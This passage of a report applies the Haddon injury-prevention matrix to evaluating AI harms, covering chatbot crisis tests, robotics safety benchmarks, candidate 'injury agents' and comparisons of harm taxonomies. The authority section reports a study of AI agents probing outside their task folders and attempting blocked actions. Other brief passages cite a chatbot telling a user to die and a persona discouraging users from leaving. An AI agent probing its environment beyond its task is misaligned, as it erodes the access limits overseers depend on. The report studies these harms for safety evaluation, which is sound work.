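- **Prevent the creation of the hazard.** If the developer removes a persona that discourages users from ending a conversation, do users lose anything they value?
- **Reduce the amount of it.** Do unsafe replies become more common in very long sessions, and does a limit on length help?
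- **Prevent its release.** Does the chatbot withhold information that could help someone hurt themselves, even when the user gives an innocent reason for asking?
- **Separate it from the person.** Does the chatbot help the user put time and distance between themselves and anything they might use?
- **Put up a barrier.** If the evaluator inserts a harmful draft reply, does the safety filter stop it before it reaches the screen?
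- **Begin to counter the damage.** If the user says they are already hurt, does the chatbot immediately tell them to contact emergency services?

The fourth question has clinical support, since Whiteside describes reducing access to lethal means as one of the most effective ways to prevent suicide. A test that counted only refusals would give a chatbot no credit for helping someone do this.

The twelve-cell table did not produce the first question. Its cells describe a product that already exists, so it is easy to test the persona's replies without asking whether the app needs the persona. The barrier question works like the test of the pharmacy's dose checker, with the evaluator supplying the harmful reply.

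### Physical-safety tests built from hospital records

Robotics researchers have borrowed from injury prevention more literally. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark for AI models that might control robots or run on smart glasses. Many of its tests start from real injuries in the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects around 500,000 injury reports a year from about 100 US hospitals with emergency departments. Each report includes a short narrative and a diagnostic code such as "poisoning".

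The researchers built the text part of the benchmark in four steps:

1. They took narratives from 2023 and rebalanced them across the diagnostic codes, to include more of the rare injuries.
2. A language model turned each narrative into a short scenario and proposed an action for a robot or assistant. A second model criticised the draft, and the first revised it.
3. Five people answered four multiple-choice questions about each scenario: which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, how the action would affect the risk, and how severe the likely injury would be after the action.
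4. The researchers discarded scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much, which left 319.

In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her at once. A model has to recognise the risk of poisoning and judge whether telling her would reduce it.

The benchmark also has 287 short generated videos. Most are based on the same kind of injury report, and 193 show no realistic injury, to test whether models report danger where there is none. A third part contains 164 images, each with a rule about what a robot can safely handle, such as a maximum weight. These rules come from a taxonomy based on industrial robot standards, not from hospital records.

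These were the results for leading models in September 2025:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury, from text | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| Judge whether the injury would be highly severe, from text | 88.7% on average for the same models |
| Judge how an action affects the risk | 74% for the top models |
| Judge severity after the action | 66% for the top models |
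| Find the last moment to prevent an injury, on video | Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second in 56% of videos |
| Point only to objects the robot can safely handle | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The fall from 92.3% to 74% matters because a robot has to act, and a model can correctly identify that a child is at risk of poisoning but wrongly predict whether its own plan would help. The 74% is well above the 38% (121 of 319 scenarios) that a model would get by always choosing the most common answer, which is that the action makes no difference. Models also recognised risks less well on video than in text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1.

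ASIMOV-2.0 uses injury data and injury codes but not the Haddon matrix. Sorting its questions into the matrix's phases takes only a few minutes. Recognising a risk and finding the last moment to intervene belong in the pre-event row, and an action that makes an injury less severe can belong in the event row. The post-event row is empty because no question covers what a robot should do once someone is hurt, even though every narrative in NEISS describes a person who ended up in an emergency department. A home robot that sees an elderly person fall should presumably get help, but a model could score perfectly on the benchmark without knowing how to do that.

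The hospital records also limit which hazards the tests cover. Robots presumably caused very few of the injuries in 2023, so the narratives mostly describe the dangers of homes without robots. Jindal and colleagues chose not to wait for accidents involving physical AI, because the data would be scarce and people would have to get hurt first. That seems right, although tests for injuries specific to robots then need another source of data.

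Other robotics researchers have since built on similar material. *EMBGuard* (2026) uses NEISS and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases to sort household hazards by how they injure people, with categories for falls, cuts, crushing and electric shock. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) provides 13,200 clips about robots injuring people. Some involve malicious instructions and others involve actions that look harmless, so an evaluator could separate the two by intent, as injury statisticians do.

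Newer models have improved on the injury-report tasks. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a vendor's summary, says Google's robotics models are 6% ahead of Gemini 3.0 Flash on text scenarios and 10% ahead on video. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports further gains on tests of safety instructions and closeness to people. But the July model card from Google DeepMind (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work.

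Models still have plenty of room to improve on harder tests. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand hazards around a robot and make safe decisions, with 1,092 tasks about single moments and 540 about longer sequences. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, made completely correct decisions in 56.1% of the single-moment tasks and 61.5% of the longer ones. These scores aren't comparable with those on ASIMOV-2.0 because the tasks and scoring differ.

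### More attention to what happens after an incident

The post-event row that ASIMOV-2.0 leaves empty is getting more attention elsewhere in AI safety. In May 2026, AI scientists, developers and officials met in Singapore to update a shared list of research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 list had three parts: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 consensus adds a fourth, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone is not enough.

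Much of the new part would fit in the bottom row of a Haddon matrix. It includes reporting incidents, responding to them, and helping institutions recover. For mental health, the participants want organisations to have clear processes for escalating concerns about users and reporting incidents. An evaluator could test these processes with a staged complaint.

But societal resilience is broader than the post-event phase, because it also covers teaching people to recognise AI-generated scams and preparing for biological attacks. A lesson that stops someone from falling for a scam is a pre-event measure under Runyan's rule about when a measure takes effect. The Singapore list is good evidence that researchers want more work on the aftermath of incidents, but it is not evidence that post-event tests find failures that other tests miss.

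### Finding countermeasures and scoring models

Injury researchers designed the matrix for planning prevention, not for evaluation. Hosking and colleagues present it as a way to identify potential causes of injury and interventions, and Salio and colleagues call it a planning tool. *Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children* describes it as a model for finding the sources of preventable injuries and the points at which someone could prevent them. Because the matrix produces a table of things to do, a critic could fairly object that an AI evaluator needs a measurement instead, and that nothing in Haddon's work explains how to evaluate a chatbot.

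An evaluator can use the injury-prevention matrix to choose tests, much as a safety planner uses it to choose protections, because every countermeasure implies a test of whether it works. If the countermeasure is a crisis link in the app, the evaluator can check that the link works. If it is training the model to encourage medical care, the evaluator can test the model in a conversation with a simulated user who has survived a suicide attempt.

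The critic is right about scoring, though. The evaluator still has to write definitions and set a rule for failure in each cell, and the matrix doesn't help with either. Adding the twelve results together would make little sense, since they include a percentage of unsafe replies, a waiting time in minutes, and the share of users who received care. Reporting each cell separately would be better, with untested cells left blank.

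That makes models harder to compare. A crisis service's waiting time can't be used to tell whether one model is safer than another, and the same model may do well in one app and badly in the next. AILuminate would be more useful to a purchasing manager choosing between ten models. The matrix is more useful to a developer deciding whether one product is ready for people in crisis, or to a regulator asking what that developer hasn't tested.

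Filling the table also takes time. An evaluator can run a thousand single-message prompts in an afternoon, while the study of lonely users takes at least a month and needs a comparison group. Evaluators could weigh cost and feasibility, as Runyan did for countermeasures, and leave some cells blank as long as they explain why.

The matrix helps least when a harm has no clear event to put in the middle row. An evaluator can define when a suicidal crisis begins, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary. But a lonely user who gradually stops seeing friends may never reach a moment that separates "before" from "after".

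## Whether AI harm has an equivalent of energy

The table for the suicidal crisis puts the AI system in the column where Haddon had the vehicle, but leaves open what the AI system carries. In a car crash, the vehicle carries mechanical energy. The World Health Organization's definition of injury still rests on Haddon's and Gibson's idea that energy does the damage. *Developing a Fundamental Theoretical Definition for Athletic Injury* (Kalkhoven, 2026) quotes that definition, under which an injury is a bodily lesion that results from acute exposure to energy "in amounts that exceed the threshold of physiological tolerance".

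Some AI harms don't need an equivalent of energy because the injury agent is physical. When a robot drops a box on someone's foot, mechanical energy breaks the bone. In the painkiller case, the drug poisons the child, and the chatbot's wrong figure is a pre-event factor. An equivalent would be most useful for harms that have no physical agent, such as loneliness, discrimination and lost income.

### Three candidates and four questions

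To do for AI harm what energy did for injuries, a candidate would have to do well on four questions: whether the harm requires it, whether its dose can be measured, whether a larger dose predicts worse harm, and whether naming it suggests countermeasures.

The questions and parts of the candidates for an equivalent of energy are original to this report. The idea that information is an injury agent comes from research on violence and suicide, and this report extends it to AI harm in general. Epidemiologists already study time in contact with AI as an exposure, but they don't present it as a counterpart to energy. Nobody seems to have proposed an AI system's authority and tool access as an injury agent, although security engineers already try to score and limit them.

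| Candidate | Must it be present? | Does it have a dose? | Does the dose predict severity? | Does it suggest countermeasures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, for comparison | In almost every physical injury | Yes, in joules | Largely, along with how quickly it reaches the body | Yes |
| Information reaching a person | Only if nearly everything counts as information | Messages can be counted, but their meaning can't | Sometimes | Yes |
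| Authority and tool access | No | Only rough scores | It limits the worst direct damage | Yes |
| Time in contact | No | Yes, in minutes | Inconsistently | A few |

### Information reaching a person

*Infobugs* (Xiang, 2021), an editorial in *Injury Prevention*, proposed that messages are the agent of contagious violence and suicide. An "infobug" can be any message, image or piece of data. Newspapers, websites and phones carry it, and it infects the mind through reading, watching or listening. Like a germ, it doesn't always cause harm by itself, because some people are more susceptible than others. The outcome also depends on the dose, such as the amount of violent content in the media, and on how harmful the message is. Some infobugs are beneficial and spread kindness.

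Xiang found the Haddon matrix unsatisfactory for two reasons. It emphasises energy transfer and lists different agents for different injuries, so it doesn't explain how one suicide or assault leads to another. It also predates the internet, cyberbullying and social media. The second problem is easy to fix by adding a column for the digital setting, as in the chatbot table. The first is more serious, because energy can explain how a person died but not why more deaths followed the news of it.

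Earlier the same year, *Suicide and the agent–host–environment triad* (Keyes, Kandula and colleagues, 2021) also sorted the causes of suicide without using energy. Its agents include contact with someone else's suicidal behaviour and sensational media reports, which can affect many people at once, like a contaminated well. It compares the method of suicide to a vector. Host factors include earlier attempts and psychiatric disorders, and environmental factors include recessions and access to firearms. In the five months after the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, the US suicide rate was more than 10% above what researchers expected. Keyes and colleagues consider this consistent with a causal effect but not proof of one.

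The scheme is useful for monitoring suicide, its intended purpose. But a category that contains news reports, other people and methods is closer to Gordon's list of loose boards and glass doors than to Haddon's single agent.

Researchers don't agree on what "contagion" means either. *Suicide Contagion* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 340 publications and found that 20.3% used the word to mean only that suicides cluster, 68.5% used it for a mechanism behind the clusters, and 11.2% didn't define it clearly. Under the first usage, citing a cluster as evidence of contagion is circular. Cheng and colleagues also reject "transmission" as a double metaphor, because the things that supposedly pass between people, such as stress or a willingness to act, are not tangible like a virus. They prefer "imitation", which researchers can test.

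Xiang's later proposal partly answers this objection, because researchers can find and count messages. But a message's effect depends on how the reader interprets it. Xiang suggested analysing the binary code of infobugs much as geneticists sequence DNA. That seems unlikely to help much, since a threat translated into French has different code but the same meaning.

It is also doubtful that information must be present in every case of a harm. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (Shaman, Kandula and colleagues, 2024) models US suicides on the assumption that 10% come from contagion, which leaves 90% with other origins. The 10% figure is near the top of the range in an earlier study of clusters among young people. A defender of infobugs could reply that some other message, such as a diagnosis or an eviction notice, reached the people in the other 90%. But then the agent would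 include almost everything anyone reads or hears, and finding it in a particular case would explain very little.

The evidence on dose is mixed. In the model, the influence of earlier deaths on people already thinking about suicide roughly tripled after Williams's death, then returned to its previous level within about two weeks, which fits a short burst of exposure. But other researchers found more suicides than expected in Canada and Australia and no significant increase in England and Wales, perhaps because the coverage or the audience differed.

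The amount of information in a chatbot's answer is an even worse guide to the severity of harm. One extra zero in the dose makes the painkiller answer dangerous, while ten accurate pages about the same drug may do no harm.

Treating information as the equivalent of energy is much more useful for suggesting countermeasures. A developer can train a model to withhold a message, add a filter to block it, or send a correction afterwards. The comparison with disease has also led to research on prevention. The sociologist David Phillips likened reduced publicity to quarantine, and Cheng and colleagues report that suicides in Austria fell when newspapers gave them less publicity. Studies of guidelines for journalists have had mixed results.

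### Authority and tool access

Information can't account for all AI harm, because an AI agent can delete a database without persuading anyone. In that case, the agent's permissions matter more.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) comes close to defining a measure of how much authority an AI agent has. It rates the agent's potential impact from 1, for a system that only looks things up, to 10, for one that can change a trading system without human confirmation. It also rates autonomy from 1 to 5 and adds a score for the number and severity of the tools available. These ratings could help a bank decide which AI agents to check first. But managers assign the impact ratings by judgement, and a 10 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as a 5.

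Authority doesn't add up the way energy does, either. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions that each look harmless can be risky together. For example, an AI agent can leak customer files by email only if it can both read the files and send email. An agent with no access to sensitive data may also be able to approve access for someone else, which a count of its own permissions would miss.

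An AI system also doesn't need authority to cause harm. The painkiller chatbot has no tools, but the parent acts on its advice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that malicious users can exploit a system with little autonomy, and well-meaning users can act on bad advice.

Authority limits how much damage an AI agent can do directly, much as the petrol in a car's tank limits the size of a fire but doesn't determine whether one starts. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed 200 AI agents through the same 18 tasks in a standard virtual environment. They recorded "probing", which included looking outside the task folder and trying actions that the environment blocked. At least one instance of probing was recorded for 72 agents and none for the other 128, so access alone can't explain who probed. However, probing is a hazard, and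 the study did not measure harm.

The same study still gives a reason to limit authority. After an AI agent opened a file its task didn't need, its odds of probing later in the task were about twice as high. If the first behaviour causes the second, restricting which files AI agents can open might prevent about a quarter of probing events, although the estimate ranges from 5% to 38%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar countermeasure, least privilege, which gives an AI agent only the permissions its current task requires and makes it get explicit authorisation for any others. This is close to Haddon's second strategy, reducing the amount of the hazard.

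### Time in contact

Time spent using AI is the easiest dose to measure. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) propose studying AI much as epidemiologists study air pollution, including how intensely and for how long people use it. They separate personal exposure, such as talking to a chatbot, from ambient exposure, such as having an insurer use AI to decide a claim. Ambient exposure can harm someone who has never used a chatbot. Parikh and colleagues also expect that the effect may change direction with the dose, with moderate use helping and extreme use harming.

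Experiments have produced different results on how contact with AI affects loneliness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users were paid to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. The two-week break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction, even though most participants used AI for practical tasks and not for company. Both results could be right, since adding ten minutes of chat a day is different from interrupting an established habit.

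Neither experiment compared several doses. Use varied more in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Their average daily use ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes. People who used it longer ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it, so something else about the heavy users may explain the difference.

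*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being through less contact with people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, so the researchers had to correct statistically for the missing responses.

How the model behaves during those minutes also matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned these versions to 2,028 British adults, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Warmer versions produced more attachment overall, including more sadness when conversations ended, but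 attachment peaked at a moderate setting. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

This is the best evidence that researchers can set a dose for a psychological effect of AI. But the dose is warmth rather than time, and the warmest setting didn't have the largest effect. Sadness at the end of a chat is also much milder than a serious harm.

Time in contact is probably more useful as a measure of exposure, the denominator of a rate, than as an equivalent of energy. Road-safety researchers count deaths per mile travelled without treating miles as the cause of injury, and AI harms could similarly be counted per hour of chatbot use. Evaluators can use hours to identify a few countermeasures, such as session limits, but hours are little help in deciding what to change within a session.

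### Harms in which nothing reaches the person

All three candidates fit discrimination poorly. Suppose a hiring system rejects a qualified applicant because of her age. She may receive the same email as someone it rejected for good reasons. Measuring what reached her would not reveal the discrimination, because it lies in the difference between her treatment and other people's. Job loss can pose a similar problem. A translator who loses clients to AI may have no contact with the system that replaced her, and that system may have worked perfectly.

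One possible reply is that Haddon called the missing heat in frostbite a "negative agent", so evaluators could treat a missing job or income in the same way. According to Norton and Kobusingye (2013), in *Injuries*, the definition of injury has since broadened to include damage that results in psychological harm, maldevelopment or deprivation. But cold can be measured as a temperature, and doctors know roughly how much of it a finger can stand. If any missing good can be a negative agent, evaluators can no longer use the category to decide what to measure.

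When harm builds up slowly, as it does for the lonely user from the previous sections, there is no crash or fall that an evaluator could put in the middle row. A researcher could add up the user's months of exposure, but would still have to decide when ordinary solitude became harm.

Attackers can also adapt, for example by rewriting a prompt after a chatbot refuses it, whereas mechanical energy doesn't change in response to a better airbag. This doesn't rule out an injury agent, because injury prevention also deals with assaults, in which people adapt too. But a dose that is safe in one test may not be safe in the next. A joule stays the same from year to year, but model updates change the exposure between measurements even without an attacker, as Parikh and colleagues note.

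### Injury researchers disagree about energy too

Energy is a less tidy basis for classifying injuries than its success in road safety suggests. Langley and Brenner (2004), in *What is an injury?*, argue that there is no basic scientific distinction between injury and disease. For example, doctors often call the harm from briefly breathing a toxic gas an injury, but they may call it a disease when someone breathes low concentrations of the same gas for years.

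Official definitions deal with such cases by making exceptions. *Estimating global injuries morbidity and mortality*, from the Global Burden of Disease study, counts short-term psychological harm as injury in cases of sexual violence. The International Olympic Committee's definition covers "rapid or repetitive" transfers of kinetic energy, which includes damage that builds up over many training sessions. Kalkhoven criticises that definition for leaving out tolerance thresholds. So AI researchers shouldn't reject a candidate equivalent of energy just because it fits borderline cases badly, although the candidates for AI harm also fit central cases badly.

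Other critics object to looking for a single cause at all. In *From monocausality to systems thinking*, Hulme and Finch (2015) trace the search for a single cause back to Robert Koch, who set out rules in the late nineteenth century for proving that one microbe causes one disease. Some microbes did not fit these rules, and epidemiologists later turned to models with many causes, especially for chronic illness. Hulme and Finch want sports researchers to make a similar change. A runner's injury may depend on the runner's strength and shoes, but also on coaches, shoe marketing, street design and running clubs' policies. These influences can reinforce one another, so studying each separately may miss how the injury came about.

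Researchers have made similar arguments about AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that risk depends on how the parts of a system fit together, and that AI research pays too little attention to safety at that level. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* attributes delusions that develop during heavy chatbot use to an interaction between the person, the platform and the context. The paper calls it equally plausible that existing psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots heavily, which then worsens their condition.

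This critique applies more strongly to the search for a single cause than to Haddon's work. He never claimed that energy was the only cause of a crash injury, and Hulme and Finch credit him with an early ecological view of injury. They also present systems methods as adding to conventional studies, and admit that nobody can yet build a systems model that is both numerically precise and realistic. An evaluator who accepts their argument might use a method like STPA to trace the interactions, but would still need a way to decide which outcomes are severe.

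### Keeping the phases without the energy

Evaluators can use Haddon's phases and factors without his theory of energy, which is the best reply to all these objections. None of the twelve tests in the chatbot table requires naming an injury agent. Keyes and colleagues sorted suicide risks by host and environment without one unified agent. Epidemiologists have also made progress on chronic disease without one. Jiang and Colditz cite the long-running studies that followed large groups of people, recorded what they did, and linked smoking to heart disease, stroke and cancer.

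Haddon used energy to decide which injuries belonged together. Without an equivalent for AI harms, evaluators have to choose between grouping them by topic, outcome or pathway.

Evaluators have no known threshold at which flattery or false reassurance becomes harmful. An engineer can calculate how far a seat belt reduces a driver's deceleration and compare the result with what people have survived. An evaluator can count flattering replies, but has to rely on judgement or long studies of users to decide how many are too many.

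Not knowing AI harm's equivalent of energy may matter most in the event row. Most of the lives that NHTSA credits vehicle safety technology with saving were saved by protection during the crash, which works mainly by managing the energy that reaches the body. An evaluator who doesn't know the equivalent can still ask what happens during a crisis, but has less idea what to reduce. A filter that blocks a harmful reply before it reaches the screen is similar to an airbag, but it can't help a translator who has lost her clients.

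Evaluators could recover some of this by choosing a causal agent for one family of harms at a time. For a companion app, they could vary the model's warmth, as Kirk and colleagues did, and measure how much contact users have with friends at each setting. For an AI agent with tools, they could add permissions one at a time and in combination, and record the worst action that each set allows. To find discrimination, they would do better to submit matched applications that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the decisions.

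## How existing harm taxonomies compare

Researchers have published dozens of harm taxonomies that evaluators can start from when choosing whether to classify harms by topic, outcome or pathway. Six of them show how much they can differ.

*Sociotechnical Harms* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorts the harms in them into five types. Representational harms reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups, and allocative harms distribute resources unfairly. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms damage relations between people or communities, and social system harms affect society more broadly, for example by increasing inequality.

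The CSET framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) is based on a year of annotating about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database. It separates tangible harm, which an observer can verify, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering. It also separates harm that definitely occurred from harm that had a reasonable chance of occurring. Users can add their own subcategories.

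*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) is intended for the public. More than 25 volunteers built the taxonomy using over 1,500 entries in the AIAAIC Repository, a public record of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. They also read existing taxonomies and human-rights charters, and asked outside experts for comments.

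*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents HARM66+, a list of harms drawn from existing literature. Khan and Prithula checked its categories against eleven ethical theories, including utilitarianism and the ethics of care.

In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed sorting harms into three layers by where they arise. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers as the AI system's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its effects on wider systems such as markets and institutions. The sixth taxonomy is the list of domains that Slattery and colleagues compiled at MIT alongside their causal taxonomy.

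| Taxonomy | Purpose | Axis | Categories | Source | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger's layers | Evaluate generative AI | Where the harm arises | 3 | Researchers' proposal | Type of damage, who suffers it |
| Shelby's sociotechnical harms | Help developers anticipate harm | Type of social damage | 5 | 172 articles and frameworks | Harms missing from research by mid-2022 |
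| CSET framework | Make incident records comparable | Whether harm is observable, whether it occurred | 2 main types, the rest open | About 100 incidents, talks with other organisations | Severity and spread, planned for later |
| AIAAIC-based taxonomy | Inform the public, journalists and campaigners | Type of damage | 9 types, 69 specific harms | Incidents, earlier taxonomies, rights charters, consultation | Causes, long-term risks |
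| MIT domains | Give everyone a common reference | Mostly type of hazard or harm | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | 74 frameworks | Likelihood, severity, interactions between risks |
| HARM66+ | Support ethical analysis and scoring | What is harmed, then type of damage | 2 domains, 11 categories, 66 or more harms | Literature and ethical theories | Pathway from the AI system to the harm |

None of the six taxonomies divides harm by phase. If a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose for a child, and then gives bad advice once the child is vomiting, both mistakes would go under "false or misleading information" in the MIT taxonomy.

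The results of a comparison like this one depend on who makes it. Abercrombie and colleagues compared nine taxonomies using the nine types of harm from their own, so it is unsurprising that only theirs covered all nine types. They also recorded the OECD's taxonomy as leaving out environmental harm. The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident includes it, but they had worked from an OECD document published a year earlier.

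### How the MIT team merged 74 frameworks

One word can refer to several risks. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model leaks personal data from its training material or that a government spies on its citizens. Slattery and colleagues therefore had to compare what each framework described as well as the headings it used. They built their list of domains in four steps:

1. They searched research databases and found 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their decisions which records to show next. This search and the follow-up to it produced 43 suitable documents, and later recommendations added 31.
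2. They copied out each document's risk categories in the original wording, which gave 1,725 entries.
3. They took an existing taxonomy as a first draft. This was an earlier list by Weidinger and colleagues, published in 2022, with six areas of risk from language models.
4. They sorted the entries into the draft, looked at what didn't fit, revised the categories and repeated the process until the relevant risks had a place.

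The entries that most often didn't fit concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and competition or poor governance among their developers. The final version has seven domains and holds 1,506 of the entries, or 87%. Most of the others were too vague to sort or did not describe a risk.

This method is much quicker than building categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the first draft influences the result. If they had started from Shelby's five types, they might have produced quite different domains from the same 1,725 entries.

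Causes and domains belong in separate lists because they answer different questions. If a chatbot leaks a hospital's patient records, "privacy" describes the result and "human error" may describe the cause, so the leak would fit in two places on a combined list. Causal categories alone can also be too broad to tell readers what the risk is.

However, the domain taxonomy also sorts some harms by cause. The domain "malicious actors and misuse" depends on intent, and another covers AI systems that fail or lack some ability. A false news story belongs under misinformation if a chatbot got the facts wrong, but under malicious actors if a propagandist used the chatbot to write it. An evaluator who wants to record outcome and intent separately would have to rework these domains first.

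The repository has grown quickly. Its first version held more than 700 risks from 43 frameworks, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. In December 2024 it had 23 subdomains (MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024)). A year later, its fourth version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025)). It now holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, in 24 subdomains. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) was still using those risk and framework totals in October.

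The number of catalogued risks has more than doubled, while the number of subdomains has grown by one. That may mean the subdomains cover the subject well, or that newer frameworks mostly repeat older ones. No framework covers all 24 subdomains. The average one covers 8, and the broadest covers 20. Only 7% of frameworks include risks from several AI systems interacting, although companies increasingly run AI agents in teams.

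### Two incidents from November 2024

The study by Allmendinger and colleagues, which compares AI incidents with companies' financial disclosures, includes two incidents from November 2024. In one, a graduate student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for help with homework about ageing adults, and the chatbot called the student "a burden on society" and told them to die. In the other, Google changed how its search engine ranks pages, and independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic, which put their income and press freedom at risk.

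They coded the Gemini message as a capability problem in Weidinger's layers and as toxic content in the MIT taxonomy. The other entries below are based on each taxonomy's definitions, and another coder might reasonably classify them differently.

| Taxonomy | Gemini's message | Lost traffic to Turkish media |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger's layers | Capability | Systemic, or capability if the ranking change was an error |
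| Shelby's sociotechnical harms | Interpersonal is closest | Allocative and social system |
| CSET framework | Intangible harm that occurred | Tangible for lost revenue, intangible for press freedom |
| AIAAIC-based taxonomy | Psychological: intimidation, perhaps dehumanisation | Financial and business; human rights and civil liberties |
| MIT domains | Exposure to toxic content | Power centralisation or pollution of the information ecosystem |
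| HARM66+ | Mental health harm and two kinds of technological harm | Social, cultural and political harm |

The Gemini case fits several of these taxonomies awkwardly. Shelby's interpersonal type concerns relations between people, and no other person took part in this conversation. "Representational" fits no better, because the message didn't stereotype a social group. Two categories in the MIT taxonomy apply, since the message was toxic and the chatbot also malfunctioned. In close calls, the codebook that Allmendinger and colleagues used puts systems misbehaving on their own under misinformation or system failures, but they presumably didn't consider this a close call.

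The message fits too many labels in HARM66+. It could be "mental health harm", which is in the human half of the taxonomy, or "AI and automation harm" or "cognitive and psychological tech harm", which are in the non-human half. Almost every AI incident could count as "AI and automation harm", so that label adds little information. Khan and Prithula intended their categories not to overlap, and tested them by removing each one in turn and checking whether some harms could no longer be expressed. All eleven passed, but the test shows only that each category is needed, and necessary categories can still overlap.

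The Turkish case needs two labels in most of the taxonomies because the outlets could lose revenue and their readers could lose independent news. A coder limited to one label has to leave out one of these harms. HARM66+ has an entry for people who lose money but none for organisations that lose revenue. The MIT taxonomy has no category for press freedom, and its definition of a polluted information ecosystem is mainly about personalised misinformation. The CSET framework counts a threat to revenue as potential harm until the revenue falls.

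A category based on outcome can also change with what happens later. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot for months. The paper classifies the death as loss of life, a physical harm, and records the psychological pathway separately as a design failure. The Gemini message frightened the student for more than a day, so it counts as psychological harm, but the same message could have led to physical harm if someone else had received it. An evaluator who gets such a message in a test has no outcome to record and must sort it by topic or by the worst plausible outcome.

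### How to build a crosswalk, and what it loses

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. To build one, an analyst compares the definitions and records whether two categories match exactly, one contains the other, or they only partly overlap. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes tools that store such links in a standard format and connect IBM's list of AI risks with those of MIT, the US standards agency NIST and others. It also helps to code a sample of items under both taxonomies, since similar definitions may work differently in practice.

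Allmendinger and colleagues built part of a crosswalk when they grouped some MIT subdomains under Shelby's types:

| MIT subdomain | Shelby's type |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | Representational, or allocative if the harm is economic |
| Toxic content | Representational if it affects a group or society |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | Social system |
| Disinformation and surveillance | Social system |
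| Power centralisation | Social system |

In this mapping, discrimination splits into two of Shelby's types, while three other subdomains merge into one. Mappings between taxonomies are usually many-to-many because the taxonomies classify harms along different axes. Shelby's types depend on whether people lose standing or resources, and discrimination can cause either loss. Some items have no match, such as Gemini's message to one student, which is toxic content but affected neither a group nor society.

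Scores don't convert well from one taxonomy to another. Suppose a chatbot fails 10 of 100 discrimination prompts. Sixty of the prompts ask for stereotypes and 40 ask the chatbot to choose between job applicants, and all ten failures are among the 40. If an analyst carries the 10% failure rate across the crosswalk, it will appear under both representational and allocative harm, but the correct rates are 0% and 25%, respectively. The analyst can find these rates only by labelling each prompt.

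*DANGERLENS* (2026) maps the categories in existing safety benchmarks to eight kinds of hazard and labels each prompt according to its original category. No one checked the labels individually. The study compared two conditions using the same prompts and labels, so a wrong label couldn't create a difference between the conditions, but it could put a difference under the wrong kind of hazard.

Even when a crosswalk matches the categories of two benchmarks, the benchmarks may have different rules for what counts as a failure. If both have a category for medical advice, but one checks for disclaimers and the other for accuracy, their scores measure different things.

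Some documents have no risk categories to compare. For example, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess the impact of their AI systems but doesn't list the risks to assess, so *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) concludes that evaluators need a separate list alongside it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) says that most crosswalks between AI risk frameworks match their controls but pay too little attention to differences in legal status, who the rules apply to and what counts as a risk, so a match can fail without anyone noticing.

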